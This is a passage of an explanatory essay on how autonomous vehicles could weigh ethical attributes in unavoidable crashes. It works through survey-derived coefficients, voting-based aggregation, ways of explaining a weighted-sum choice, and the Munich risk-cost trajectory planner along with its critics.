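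Decision analysts also look for contradictions in people's answers. Baron quotes advice from Keeney and Raiffa, who wrote a textbook on decisions with several objectives, that an analyst should show people where their answers conflict and repeat that part of the interview. Keeney and Raiffa expect this to work because people are usually less sure of some answers than others and will revise those. Baron and his co-workers found some support for this when they asked people to value states of health. Participants did not seriously object to the checks, and different methods agreed better after participants corrected their answers.

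### Weights from the choices of 87 people

In their companion study of December 2025, Gros and colleagues asked people to choose between outcomes and inferred the weights from those choices, rather than asking for the weights directly. They used this method, called discrete choice modelling, because people often struggle to put their preferences into words. They recruited 89 people on campus and excluded two after attention checks. Of the participants, 78% were students and 80% were aged 18 to 24, and the paper describes the sample as Dutch university students.

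The scenarios described six attributes, each with four levels. Five came from the earlier list, and the sixth was environmental harm. The levels of legality, for example, were, in order, following all the rules, briefly entering a bus lane, speeding by 10–20 km/h in a residential area, and running a red light. The researchers generated 30 pairs of outcomes and gave each participant 24 of them as text. Participants could pick either outcome or "no choice", which meant the vehicle took no action.

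Of the 30 pairs, 12 were critical, meaning that both outcomes involved a severe injury or a death. In the other 18, nobody suffered more than a minor injury. The researchers never asked participants to choose between a severe injury and a minor one, because they expected participants to avoid the severe injury regardless of anything else. They wrote this expectation into the goal function as a rule that applies before any weighing. If one option involves at most a minor injury and the other involves a severe injury or death, the vehicle takes the less harmful option. It adds up the weights only when both options fall into the same group.

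The most consequential part of the goal function is therefore based on a pilot study, for which the researchers report ten participants, and not on the choices of the 87 participants in the main study, who never faced that trade-off. Everyone in the main study agreed afterwards that a vehicle should always take physical harm into account, but that is a weaker claim than saying physical harm should always take priority.

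For each group, the researchers fitted a multinomial logit model, which gives every level of every attribute a coefficient and adds up the coefficients to get an option's utility, U. Leaving aside "no choice" and any tendency to favour the option on one side, the probability that someone chooses A over B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U_A − U_B))

Options with equal utility each get 50%, and an advantage of 1 point raises the probability to 73%. The table lists the coefficients in order of level.

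| Attribute | Levels | Critical | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | none / minor injury / severe injury / fatality | – / – / 0.45 / −0.70 | 1.09 / −0.03 / – / – |
| Psychological harm | none / low / moderate / severe trauma | – / – / −0.99 / −1.54 | 0.02 / −0.19 / −0.53 / −1.99 |
| Victim's responsibility | full / partial / none / victim of external factors | 0 / −1.40 / −1.89 / −1.47 | −0.23 / −0.34 / −0.72 / −0.91 |
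| Victim's age (fair innings) | 80 or over / 50–70 / 20–49 / child | 0 / −0.33 / −1.77 / −1.30 | −0.48 / −0.29 / −0.63 / −0.80 |
| Legality of the action | legal / minor / moderate / severe violation | 0 / −1.71 / −1.24 / −1.87 | 0.02 / −0.58 / −0.65 / −0.99 |
| Environmental harm | minimal / low / moderate / high | 0 / 0.49 / −0.41 / −0.60 | −0.34 / −0.32 / −0.54 / −1.00 |

These numbers are clearer than a bare weight because each belongs to a described level. In a critical scenario, running a red light lowers an option's score by 1.87 points compared with obeying the law. If two options differed only in this, the model predicts that about 87% of people would choose the legal one. However, the levels are coarse, and every outcome in the survey was certain, whereas a vehicle would have to score risks such as a 3% chance of a severe injury.

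Gros and colleagues conclude that people's priorities change with the stakes. For example, the weight against harming someone who bore no responsibility was 1.89 in critical scenarios and 0.72 in the others. But these weights are coefficients from two separate logit models, and comparing them is risky because a coefficient is larger when people answer more consistently as well as when they care more about the attribute.

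### Coefficients that look wrong

The coefficient for severe injury is positive, which probably reflects how the model was set up rather than a preference for injury. Every option in a critical scenario involved either a severe injury or a death, and the model gave a coefficient to both. Adding 1 point to each coefficient and subtracting 1 from the model's constants for options A and B would leave every prediction unchanged. Only the difference between the two coefficients is meaningful, and it shows that participants preferred a severe injury to a death by 1.15 points. A trace that listed "severe injury: +0.45" as a reason for an action would be arithmetically correct, but it would appal readers because it seems to count the injury as a benefit.

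The coefficients for legality are harder to justify. In critical scenarios, a minor violation lowers an option's score by 1.71 points and a moderate one by only 1.24, so a vehicle using these coefficients would choose to speed through a residential area rather than briefly enter a bus lane. It would also choose to harm a child rather than an adult aged 20 to 49, if nothing else differed. Few participants would defend either preference. The standard errors, which show how far an estimate might be off, are 0.38 and 0.32 for the two violations and above 0.6 for the two age groups. They are large compared with the gaps of about 0.47, but they are not enough on their own to establish whether the reversals are real, because the errors in the estimates are correlated.

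### How a model can predict well with uncertain weights

Two attributes that a vehicle calculates from age alone can swap weights without changing any choice, and the same can happen with attributes that always appear together in a survey. Suppose the survey option with a severe traffic violation always also leaves somebody severely traumatised, and people avoid it. An analyst could put a 2-point penalty on the violation, put it on the trauma, or split it between them, and predict the same answers. But if a vehicle on the road considers running a red light when this would traumatise nobody, the penalty could be anything from 0 to 2 points, depending on how the analyst assigned it.

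In real surveys, attributes overlap only partly, so the data favour some versions over others, but sometimes only slightly. Analysts can detect the problem by checking whether the estimates are correlated, meaning that an error in one could be offset by an error in another. Gros and colleagues found 13 pairs of parameters with correlations stronger than 0.8, positive or negative, in the critical model and 30 in the non-critical one. They interpret some of these as moral associations in participants' minds. But correlations between estimates can also arise from which levels happened to appear together in the scenarios, and they raise this possibility for one pair.

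The number of scenarios limits the critical model further. Participants gave 837 answers to critical scenarios, but to only 12 different questions. More answers to the same question show more precisely how many people prefer A to B, but not which attribute led to that preference. Twelve comparisons can determine at most 12 independent quantities, and the critical model had to estimate 14 gaps between levels. The remaining information had to come from the "no choice" answers, which made up 3.4% of responses in the whole study.

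Omitting an attribute from the survey can also distort the weights of those that remain. The researchers left out perceived vulnerability, although it had ranked third in critical scenarios in their earlier study. If a participant spared a child because children cannot get out of the way, the model could only record this as a preference based on fair innings.

The researchers removed or merged the most problematic parameters, including the −1.24 for a moderate violation, leaving about 14 in each model. They report that the remaining coefficients all had the expected signs. They then fitted the simplified models to four-fifths of the data and used them to predict the rest, repeating this five times. On average, the models correctly predicted 63.8% of choices between A and B, with a range from 57.5% to 66.6%. Guessing would have achieved 50%. The paper's tables list the coefficients of the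 full models, so the published weights belong to a different version of the goal function from the one whose accuracy was tested.

Suppose a vehicle used the full critical model and avoided an option mainly because of its coefficient for a severe violation. Saying "it avoided this option because of legality" would accurately describe the computation, but it wouldn't show that people care that much about legality. Participants seldom mentioned legality when they described their own decisions, and 21% thought a vehicle should never consider it. Their choices may have revealed a concern they couldn't articulate, as supporters of the method would expect, or the model may have attributed the effect of something else to legality. Data from the 12 critical scenarios can't distinguish between these explanations, so a manufacturer that cited "society's respect for the law" would be claiming more than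 the data support.

### Disagreement between participants

The participants also disagreed with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.29, where 1 means everyone gave the same answers and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By convention, researchers want at least 0.67 for tentative conclusions and 0.80 for firm ones.

Disagreement among participants partly explains the modest accuracy. If participants chose A and B about equally often overall, an alpha of 0.29 means that two randomly selected people gave the same answer to a scenario about 65% of the time. A formula that predicted the same answer for everyone could then have matched at most about 77% of the choices, so 63.8% is closer to the best possible accuracy than it looks. Some participants also said they might answer differently if they saw the same scenario again.

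Gros and colleagues regard this disagreement as normal in ethics, not as a flaw in their measurements. They present the study as a proof of concept that researchers can derive a goal function from people's choices, and say they deliberately kept the models simple. They concede that removing correlated parameters may have made it harder to distinguish similar levels. For future work, they suggest models in which weights vary between people, separate goal functions for groups with different values, and terms for interactions between attributes.

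These improvements would describe disagreement better, but none would by itself separate two attributes that usually appear together in the scenarios. To do that, the researchers would need more scenarios in which legality changes while trauma stays the same. Interaction terms would make the problem worse unless the researchers also collected more varied data, since each term adds another number to estimate.

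Their longer-term answer is repeated public feedback through what they call the Socio-Technological Feedback Loop, which has four connected loops. In the design loop, developers turn public preferences into rules for the vehicle, and in the governance loop, regulators check these rules against legal and moral limits. The development loop covers building and testing the system, and the operation loop covers its use on the road, which provides information for revising the other three. As a next step, the researchers plan to show people simulated decisions and the reasons for them, such as which attributes took priority. If people consistently reject decisions based on legality, the researchers will change the model.

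This could expose a coefficient that makes a vehicle speed rather than enter a bus lane, because people would object to the result. It is less likely to expose a wrong reason for a popular decision. A participant who approves of a car stopping for a child will probably accept "fair innings" as the reason, even if most people actually approve because children are vulnerable. To find such errors, the researchers would have to show people cases in which the two reasons lead to different actions.

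### Who may set the weights

Even well-determined weights would only describe what people prefer, and somebody would still have to decide whether vehicles should act on them. *Modeling Ethical and Operational Preferences in Automated Driving Systems* leaves open who decides, offering utility functions that governments, manufacturers or passengers can adapt to their own ethical perspective. The choice matters because these groups bear different risks. An owner who could set the weights could increase their own safety by putting other people at greater risk, as the simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues showed. A manufacturer would have an interest in weights that reduced its legal costs.

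Experts can turn a vague value into a scale and point out contradictions, but knowing how likely a broken leg is does not entitle them to decide how many seconds of delay are worth accepting to avoid one. Legislators have a better claim to decide this, since voters can remove them. So far, the rules officials have proposed tend to exclude some attributes without setting weights for the rest. Germany's ethics commission, for example, ruled out considering age in unavoidable accidents but did not specify a weight for delay.

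A survey could fill that gap, but a widespread preference can still be wrong. The Utrecht participants often described fair innings as ethically problematic, and some pointed out that German law would forbid it, yet their choices followed it. A designer who sets weights from those choices adopts a principle that many of the participants reject when they think about it. No participant was over 54, and the critical model they produced gives the lowest penalty for harming someone over 80, so the people whom such weights would put at greater risk had no part in setting them.

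The best reply is that a democratic process can make the weights legitimate. Philosophers have not agreed on how to weigh these attributes, and vehicles will trade them off anyway, so the people who share the roads should have a say in how. Gros and colleagues point out that democracies work despite lasting disagreement about values. Someone who loses a fair vote can accept the result without thinking it correct, but has no such reason to accept weights that a company chose in private.

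This reply supports public decisions better than surveys. Voters in a democracy can hear opposing arguments, courts can protect minorities from the majority, and a later parliament can repeal a bad law. A questionnaire filled in on a campus offers none of this. A legislature could reasonably use its results when adopting weights, and the governance loop might develop into such an arrangement, but the authority would come from the legislature's decision and not from the average of the answers.

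### Letting models of voters decide

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, came closer to holding an election. They used 18,254,285 choices that 1,303,778 people made on the Moral Machine website and described each outcome by 23 features, including the number of characters of each type who would die, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally.

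After collecting the voters' choices, the researchers fit a separate model to each voter, with one weight per feature. They then average all 1.3 million sets of weights into one. When a dilemma arises, the vehicle scores each option with the average weights and chooses the one with the highest score. The researchers prove that, if the averaged model correctly describes the voters, every common voting rule would count this option as a winner, so there is no need to agree on which rule to use.

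Noothigattu and colleagues start with a model of each voter, whereas Gros and colleagues fit one set of weights to everybody's answers. Averaging the voters' models removes the individual differences, however, and the result can contradict a majority. If two voters' models score A above B by 1 point each and a third scores B above A by 3 points, A wins a vote by two to one, but B's average score is higher by a third of a point. Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model's choices with simulated votes by the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten.

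These percentages are much higher than 63.8%, but they show only that the average summarizes the individual models well, not that those models match the voters. The researchers acknowledge that they could not check that match on the Moral Machine data, because they did not know what the voters would have collectively chosen in new dilemmas. They had to estimate 23 weights for each voter from only about 14 comparisons. In a test with artificial voters and 10 features, 30 comparisons per voter led to the right collective choice 84.3% of the time, and 100 comparisons raised this to 92.4%. They cite later work that improved predictions by assuming that voters' weights come from a common distribution, which lets the data from all voters inform each model.

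The researchers expect much of the noise from careless or poorly informed answers to cancel out. They quote a suggestion by Conitzer and colleagues that combining many people's views could be morally better than relying on any one person's, because individual mistakes cancel out. This is an advantage over letting a single engineer choose the weights, but it only applies to mistakes that differ between people. If most voters share a prejudice, a larger sample will just measure that prejudice more precisely. The researchers question whether gender and profession should help determine who lives, and note that the data contain no probabilities or degrees of harm.

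412 Food Rescue, a food charity in Pittsburgh, used the same approach on a smaller scale to decide which organisations should receive donations, but it chose its voters differently. They were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, who knew the problem and would be affected by the decisions. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and models trained on their answers predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. Road traffic has no comparable group of insiders, since almost everyone is exposed to it, but a panel of cyclists, older pedestrians, drivers and wheelchair users would come closer than visitors to a website.

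Noothigattu and colleagues would have the vehicle use the vote only if every technical way of avoiding the dilemma had failed and the law had not settled what to do. They would like to add ethical and legal principles over time, so that the vote, which reflects the public's average preference, decides only the cases those principles leave open. Legislators could then forbid an attribute or fix a trade-off whenever they were ready to.

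## Tracing a choice through a weighted sum

However designers chose a vehicle's weights, an analyst should be able to work out how much each attribute contributed to a choice. This is easiest when the vehicle adds up weighted scores, which not every planner does. *Modeling Ethical and Operational Preferences in Automated Driving Systems* presents its utility functions as a transparent way to model a vehicle's decisions. But a reader who can see every weight and score still needs to know what else the vehicle could have done.

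### Subtracting the rejected option

Call the chosen option a and a rejected option b, and write u_i(a) for the score of option a on attribute i. Both totals use the same attributes and weights, so the analyst can subtract one from the other term by term:

U(a) − U(b) = Σ w_i [u_i(a) − u_i(b)]

Each term on the right is one attribute's contribution to the choice. It is positive if the attribute favours a, negative if it favours b, and zero if the options score the same on it. The terms add up to the gap between the totals.

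A single option's total explains little because its zero point is arbitrary. Designers could add 10 to every legality score without changing any choice, since the addition would cancel out when one total is subtracted from another. Ouerdane (2026), in *Shedding Light on Explainability of Decisions Stemming from Additive Decision Models*, makes the same point about a score of "0.7 on price", which nobody can interpret on its own. Ouerdane adds that the model totals each option before comparing them, while people compare the options directly, one attribute at a time.

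For *Explaining and Refining Decision-Theoretic Choices*, Klein (1987) asked twelve computer operators at an IBM research centre to rank ways of dealing with a large file waiting for a broken printer. One operator preferred waiting for repairs to installing a new printer, giving "cost!" as his reason. He preferred copying the file to tape over waiting, because tape was quick. Klein thought that cost and speed had both influenced him, but each time he mentioned only the one that separated the two options. Similarly, the answer to "why did the car brake?" depends on what else the questioner thinks it could have done.

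### Brake or swerve

The coefficients that Gros and colleagues fitted to students' choices are flawed but detailed enough for a complete example. Suppose a car cannot stop in time. If it brakes in its lane (option A), it will hit a distracted pedestrian aged 20 to 49, who is partly responsible for the danger. If it swerves onto the wrong side of the road (option B), it will hit a blameless cyclist aged 50 to 70. Either victim would suffer a severe injury and moderate distress. Each coefficient already combines a weight and a score.

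| Attribute | A: brake | B: swerve | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Psychological harm | −0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Victim's responsibility | −1.40 | −1.89 | +0.49 |
| Victim's age | −1.77 | −0.33 | −1.44 |
| Legality | 0 | −1.87 | +1.87 |
| Environmental harm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −3.71 | −4.63 | +0.92 |

The fitted model also includes a constant of 2.44 for the first option on the questionnaire and 2.15 for the second. A car's manoeuvres are not listed in a questionnaire order, so the totals exclude these constants.

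The car brakes, by a margin of 0.92. The pedestrian's age counts against braking, but legality outweighs it, and responsibility also slightly favors braking. The total for braking alone doesn't show this, because legality contributes zero to it and its only positive term is for the severe injury, which is the same for both options and cancels out when they are compared.

With a gap of 0.92, the model predicts that about 72% of respondents would choose braking, because 1 / (1 + e^−0.92) is 0.715. But the car would brake every time, as it would if the model predicted 51%. A trace that reported only the chosen action would not show that more than a quarter of the people whose preferences the formula represents would probably have wanted the car to swerve.

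### Reasons, margins and flip points

A reader can take in a whole table of six attributes, but longer lists need shortening. *A Methodology for Generating Computer-based Explanations of Decision-theoretic Advice* (Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan, 1988) reports that doctors made little use of decision analysis partly because computers could hardly explain its advice without mathematical arguments.

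Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) offer one solution in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. They trained programs to predict a separate total for each type of reward, such as fuel costs or a safe landing, so that they could split a program's preference for one action over another into differences like those in the table. To shorten the list, they added up the chosen option's disadvantages, d, and looked for the smallest set of advantages whose sum is greater than d. An analyst can find this set by adding advantages, largest first, until the sum passes d.

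In the example, legality alone contributes 1.87, which exceeds the d of 1.44, so the smallest sufficient set contains only legality. Juozapaitis and colleagues also list the disadvantages that make every reason in the set necessary. Here the only one is age, so the short explanation is that legality outweighed age.

"Sufficient" here means sufficient given the other facts. Juozapaitis and colleagues contrast their method with a stricter one by Khan, Poupart and Black, which assumes that every reason left out of the explanation took its worst possible value. Legality would fail that test, because if the cyclist had been fully responsible for the danger, the car would have chosen to swerve, by a margin of 0.97, even though swerving was still illegal.

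A flip point is the value at which the choice changes. Braking and swerving tie when the penalty for the illegal swerve falls from 1.87 to 0.95, so designers could reduce that penalty by 49% and the car would still brake. An analyst can also keep the weights and change the facts. The car would have chosen to swerve by a margin of 0.95 if the swerve had been legal, and by 0.23 if braking would have killed the pedestrian. An engineer can test these counterfactual predictions by rerunning the software with the changed values.

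Splitting a choice in this way can reveal reasons the program's designers did not expect. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained a program to land a simulated spacecraft and examined its choices near the landing pad, where they expected the danger of crashing to matter most. The smallest sufficient sets instead contained bonuses for low speed and closeness to the pad, which existed only to guide training. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists six later works that combine reward decomposition with other explanation methods.

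The terms can also mislead if they are based on different futures. In a grid game, Juozapaitis and colleagues tested an earlier method that trains each part of the prediction independently. When the program stood directly below a treasure, it kept walking into a wall instead of collecting it. The gold prediction was based on the program fetching some gold next, while the treasure prediction was based on it taking the treasure. Their sum didn't match any future that the program's actual behaviour would produce. A vehicle would have the same problem if it calculated harm as if it would brake after swerving, and delay as if it would keep its speed.

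### When the margin is small

Suppose the swerve had only involved speeding by 10–20 km/h, which the survey classed as a moderate violation. The legality term falls to 1.24, and the car still brakes, but by a margin of only 0.29. Although neither person has changed, legality no longer outweighs age on its own. The smallest sufficient set now contains legality and responsibility (the pedestrian's share of the blame), which add up to 1.73.

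The result is also fragile. The standard error of the coefficient for a moderate violation is 0.32, and reducing the penalty by one standard error would make the car swerve, by a margin of 0.03. The 0.29 margin also equals the advantage the fitted model gives an option for appearing first on the questionnaire. Gros and colleagues found that advantage too small to be statistically significant. A trace showing that legality and responsibility outweighed age would still be faithful, because that is how the car chose, but without the margin a reader would think the choice was as clear as the one with a margin of 0.92.

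Labreuche (2011), in *A general framework for explaining the results of a multi-attribute preference model*, argues that explanations need several forms of reasoning because some recommendations are trivial and others are very close. He also criticizes earlier methods for not formally justifying their choice of arguments.

Ouerdane and co-workers break a close comparison into smaller ones. They match each disadvantage of the chosen option with advantages that outweigh it, and use no advantage twice. In the original example, the explanation could be that avoiding the wrong side of the road mattered more than hitting the older person instead of the younger one. A listener can disagree with this explanation, which contains no weights. Ouerdane and co-workers consider such one-to-one trades easy to follow, and trades of two advantages against one disadvantage, as in the speeding example, moderately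 demanding.

Some comparisons can't be simplified in this way. Ouerdane reports that matching one reason against several, in either direction, explained more than 90% of comparisons in artificial data and more than 99% of those from a model that predicted whether tumours were malignant. Finding such an explanation is computationally hard in general, but a computer could quickly try every combination of a vehicle's six attributes.

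A stricter approach accepts a preference only if it holds under every set of weights that fits people's stated preferences. Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues (2015) explain such preferences through a chain of simple swaps, in which one attribute gets better and another gets worse. They prove that the chain can be arbitrarily long in general, but that its length is limited when each attribute has only two reference levels. Braking to avoid the speeding swerve would probably fail this test, since slightly different weights would also fit the survey reasonably well and reverse the choice.

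### Choosing the comparison

A car usually has more than two options, and the reason given for its choice can depend on which rejected option the choice is compared with. Suppose the car could also have braked more gently in its lane, which would have killed the pedestrian. With everything else unchanged, this option scores −4.86. Hard braking scores 1.15 higher, entirely because it causes less physical harm. The manufacturer could therefore truthfully state that the car braked hard to save the pedestrian's life. It could also truthfully state that the car hit the pedestrian because avoiding him would have been illegal. The first statement is more flattering, but the second compares hard braking with the swerve, which had the second-highest score.

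In Klein's proposed software, the command WHY would compare the selected option with a few others, and WHY NOT would compare it with any option the user named. He and Edward Shortliffe later published a fuller account, *A framework for explaining decision-theoretic advice* (1994). An injured person would need something like WHY NOT, because the option they care about is the one that would have spared them. A trace should compare the chosen option with at least the runner-up, and ideally with every option on the list.

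The planner may not have generated the best option. Suppose the car could have braked and moved half a metre within its lane, leaving the pedestrian with only a minor injury. Gros and colleagues' goal function always ranks a minor injury ahead of a severe one, so this option would have been chosen. If the planner never generated it, the trace would still correctly show that braking beat swerving by 0.92 because of legality. But the severe injury would be due to the part of the planner that proposes manoeuvres, and changing the weights would not have prevented it.

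A weighted sum at least makes a missing option easy to add. In one of Klein's hypothetical dialogues, a manager tells the software about a new, cheap printer. The software prompts the manager for five numbers, such as the cost of materials and the time needed to clear the queue, and then ranks the printer third of eight options. The other options' scores stay the same, as they would in a vehicle unless its planner rescaled scores to fit the available options.

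Getting those numbers after a crash would be harder. Somebody would have to estimate how badly the pedestrian would have been injured if the car had shifted half a metre, and show that the car could have made that shift at that speed on that road. The manufacturer and the pedestrian's lawyer could dispute both points even if they agreed on every weight.

### When attributes interact

In a weighted sum, each attribute counts for the same amount whatever the others are. Several participants in the study by Gros and colleagues, however, considered moral responsibility less important when the victim was a child. The researchers did not include such interactions in their model, so in critical scenarios the difference between a blameless victim and a partly responsible one is always 0.49, whatever the victim's age.

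Suppose designers added the interaction and set the following penalties for hitting someone:

| Victim | Responsible for the danger | Blameless |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0 | 0.8 |
| Child | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The penalty for hitting a blameless child is 1.2 points higher than for hitting a responsible adult. To divide this difference between age and responsibility, an analyst could start with the responsible adult and change one fact at a time. Changing responsibility first adds 0.8, and changing age then adds 0.4. In the other order, age adds 1.0 and responsibility adds 0.2. Responsibility could therefore account for two thirds of the difference or one sixth of it, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either answer.

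The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, averages each contributor's effect over all possible orders. It would give 0.5 to responsibility and 0.7 to age. In *Explaining Multi-Criteria Decision Aiding Models with an Extended Shapley Value*, Labreuche and Fossier (2018) extend it to models that group their attributes in a hierarchy, and prove that only one measure of influence satisfies a set of conditions they consider desirable. A manufacturer could therefore publish unique shares, but their uniqueness would depend on the choice of conditions, and a critic could reasonably prefer others.

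Other measures describe the model as a whole. *Interpretation of multicriteria decision making models with interacting criteria* defines an attribute's importance as the average change it causes over the model. That could help a regulator review a formula before approving it. In a particular crash, though, an attribute with low average importance might have determined the vehicle's choice.

For a single choice, it would be better to publish the four penalties than to divide the 1.2 into two shares. A reader could then see that responsibility matters four times as much for an adult as for a child, which the shares would not show. Counterfactual questions would still have definite answers. If the car avoided the blameless child by a margin of 0.5, it would also have avoided the child if the child had been responsible, because that would have reduced the penalty by only 0.2.

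### Either side of the critical line

When only one of the injuries is severe, the harm rule in Gros and colleagues' goal function is to avoid that injury. When both are severe, the function's weights change. The choice between braking and swerving can therefore change twice as the predicted injuries get worse, even if nothing else about the scene changes.

| Predicted injuries | How the car decides | Choice |
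|---|---|---|
| Both minor | Non-critical weights | Brake, by 1.05 |
| Pedestrian severe, cyclist minor | Harm rule | Swerve |
| Both severe | Critical weights | Brake, by 0.92 |

The harm rule seems reasonable when one person would break a finger and the other would lose a leg, but it is harder to defend when both injuries are near the threshold for severe. Suppose the software rates injuries from 0 to 1 and classifies anything above 0.50 as severe. If it predicts 0.51 for the pedestrian and 0.49 for the cyclist, the car drives onto the wrong side of the road because of a difference of 0.02. If it predicts 0.51 for both, the car brakes. Small errors in the estimates could decide who gets hit. A trace of the swerve would list only the harm rule, not legality, age or responsibility.

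The change of weights can also reverse a choice without the harm rule. If the swerve had been legal, the car would have chosen to swerve by a margin of 0.95 when both injuries were severe, but to brake by a margin of 0.04 when both were minor. This is mainly because the age term shrinks from −1.44 to −0.34. Either trace would be accurate, but neither would show that a slightly different injury estimate would have brought in different weights.

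Gros and colleagues acknowledge possible "grey zones" around the threshold, where misclassification could make the car's behaviour ethically inconsistent, and they call for transparent criteria. They also expect that a car could turn a critical situation into a non-critical one by braking, so each set of weights might apply at a different moment in the same event. A trace would then have to give the injury estimates and the set of weights for each moment at which the car chose. An analyst who reruns the choice should vary the injury estimates by the software's typical error and check whether the situation would have crossed the threshold and the car would have acted differently.

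## Tracing a choice through risk costs and ranked rules

The Utrecht goal function scores outcomes as if they were certain, but planners designed for real traffic score what might happen along each path. The form of the score determines what a reader can learn from a trace.

### The Munich planner

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* presents a planner that Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp developed at the Technical University of Munich. At every time step, it repeats the same sequence:

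1. It samples many trajectories that the car could follow.
2. It estimates the risk that each trajectory places on each road user.
3. It rules out trajectories that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless no other trajectory is left.
4. It calculates a cost for each remaining trajectory and follows the cheapest.

Risk is again the probability of a collision (p) multiplied by the estimated harm (H). The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is. For harm, the researchers fitted a formula to American crash reports:

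H = 1 / (1 + e^(c_0 − c_1 Δv − c_area))

H is the estimated probability of a serious or worse injury, and Δv is the change in a person's speed caused by the crash. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with her bicycle, she undergoes about 94% of the combined change in speed. The constants come from the crash data. Pedestrians and cyclists have their own constants, and the formula leaves out age and gender. A person's risk from a trajectory is the highest value that p × H reaches along it.

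The planner then combines these risks into one cost:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

- J_B, for lowest total risk, is the average risk across all road users.
- J_E, for equal treatment, is the average difference between the risks of any two road users.
- J_M, for priority to the worst-off, is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
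- J_R, for responsibility, adds up r_i R_i, where R_i is a person's risk and r_i is their share of responsibility for it. It reduces the cost of endangering people who created the danger.

The fifth principle sets a maximum acceptable risk. The planner normally adds costs for comfort and progress to J_risk, but drops them when no trajectory stays within this limit, as in Poszler and colleagues' hazard mode.

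Suppose a car has to pass between a cyclist and an empty parked truck. It can stay near the cyclist or move towards the truck, and the two paths are equally fast and comfortable. Nobody has behaved irresponsibly. Every weight is 1, and γ is 10. The risks in this example are far higher than a real planner should accept.

| | Near the cyclist | Near the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012 | 0.005 × 0.60 = 0.003 |
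| Passenger's risk | 0.005 × 0.20 = 0.001 | 0.04 × 0.20 = 0.008 |
| Average risk (J_B) | 0.0065 | 0.0055 |
| Inequality (J_E) | 0.0110 | 0.0050 |
| Worst harm (J_M) | 0.0060 | 0.0060 |
| Total cost | 0.0235 | 0.0165 |

The car moves towards the truck. Subtracting the columns, as with any weighted sum, shows that equality accounts for 0.006 of the 0.007 difference. The first two rows also show that this move lowers the cyclist's risk and raises that of the car's own passenger by a smaller amount.

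The trace depends heavily on γ, though. Suppose moving over also means passing slightly faster, which raises the worst possible harm from 0.60 to 0.62. With γ at 10, J_M increases by 0.002 and the car still moves over. With γ at 1, J_M increases by 0.02, which outweighs everything else, and the car stays near the cyclist. Both cars have the same weights, so a manufacturer that published the weights without γ would not explain why the cars chose differently.

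A different problem is that the responsibility discount can outweigh the risk it applies to. The formula in the researchers' 2022 preprint averages the risks in J_B but sums the discounts in J_R. With four road users, each person's risk counts for a quarter in J_B. If one of them has a responsibility of 0.5, the discount subtracts half of that person's risk, so on these two terms the cost falls as the risk rises. This conflicts with the researchers' statement that the responsibility term never makes the planner seek to increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit. Dividing J_R by the number of road users would fix the problem.

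### Simulations and criticism

The Munich researchers ran the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from the United States, Europe and China. Some came from recorded traffic, and others were designed to be dangerous. They compared the ethical planner with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Most risks were close to zero, so they examined the 100 highest in each group of road users. The car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the ethical planner placed significantly less risk on others, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

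The researchers gave all the principles equal weights as an example and did not recommend any values. They also left responsibility out of the evaluation, because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. The results therefore support the planner's general approach but do not show how it would treat someone who had broken a traffic rule.

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, a comment in the journal that had published the planner. They cite both sides of a dispute in medical ethics. Beauchamp and Childress base their approach on a short list of principles, while Gert, Culver and Clouser object that such a list does not settle what to do when the principles conflict. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*,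 mention a similar complaint, that it is unclear how designers of planners that combine ethical costs select principles and resolve conflicts.

The Munich formula resolves every conflict in the sense that it always produces a lowest cost, but the only answer it provides to why equality outweighed total risk is the weights and γ. The Munich researchers do not seem to have published a direct reply to this question. However, Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, explains that he selected principles that fit existing laws and guidelines and that he could express mathematically. He also shows why one principle is not enough. Minimising total risk could place all of it on one person, while equality alone could favour two equally high risks over two low ones that differ slightly.

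Geisslinger obtained weights from a survey, the Ethical Vehicle Experiment. His critics also want the public involved. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, quotes a later book in which Paulo and Kirchmair insist that "we the people have to decide who to save". Both sides seem to agree that engineers should not settle the trade-offs alone.

### Expected and actual harm

Suppose the car moves towards the truck and hits the cyclist anyway. The trace explains why the car exposed her to a risk of 0.003, but it would have been identical if she had ridden home unharmed. Explaining her injury would also require finding out what happened after the choice. She might have swerved around a pothole, for example, when the network had predicted that she would ride straight on.

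She could also dispute the estimate. One crash cannot prove it wrong, because an event with a probability of 0.5% sometimes happens. If the software had given the same probability for 1,000 similar passes, about five collisions would be consistent with it, but 20 would not. An investigator would need records from many cars to check the estimate, because the trace of her own crash contains only the estimate itself.

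Even if the estimate was right, she might reject it as a reason for what happened to her. Her estimated risk was 0.3% of the greatest possible harm, but she has a broken leg, and the people who benefited from the pass have no injury. The best reply is that nobody can choose on the basis of harm that has not happened yet, and every other path might have been riskier. This could justify the car's choice, but it would not explain why she was injured rather than one of the other cyclists whom the car passed at the same risk.

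Expected and actual harm also differed in the Munich simulations. The ethical planner placed less estimated risk on other road users than the selfish planner did, but those road users suffered similar harm in simulated accidents under both. The researchers attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents, but still think the accidents broadly confirm their findings about risk.

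### Rulebooks

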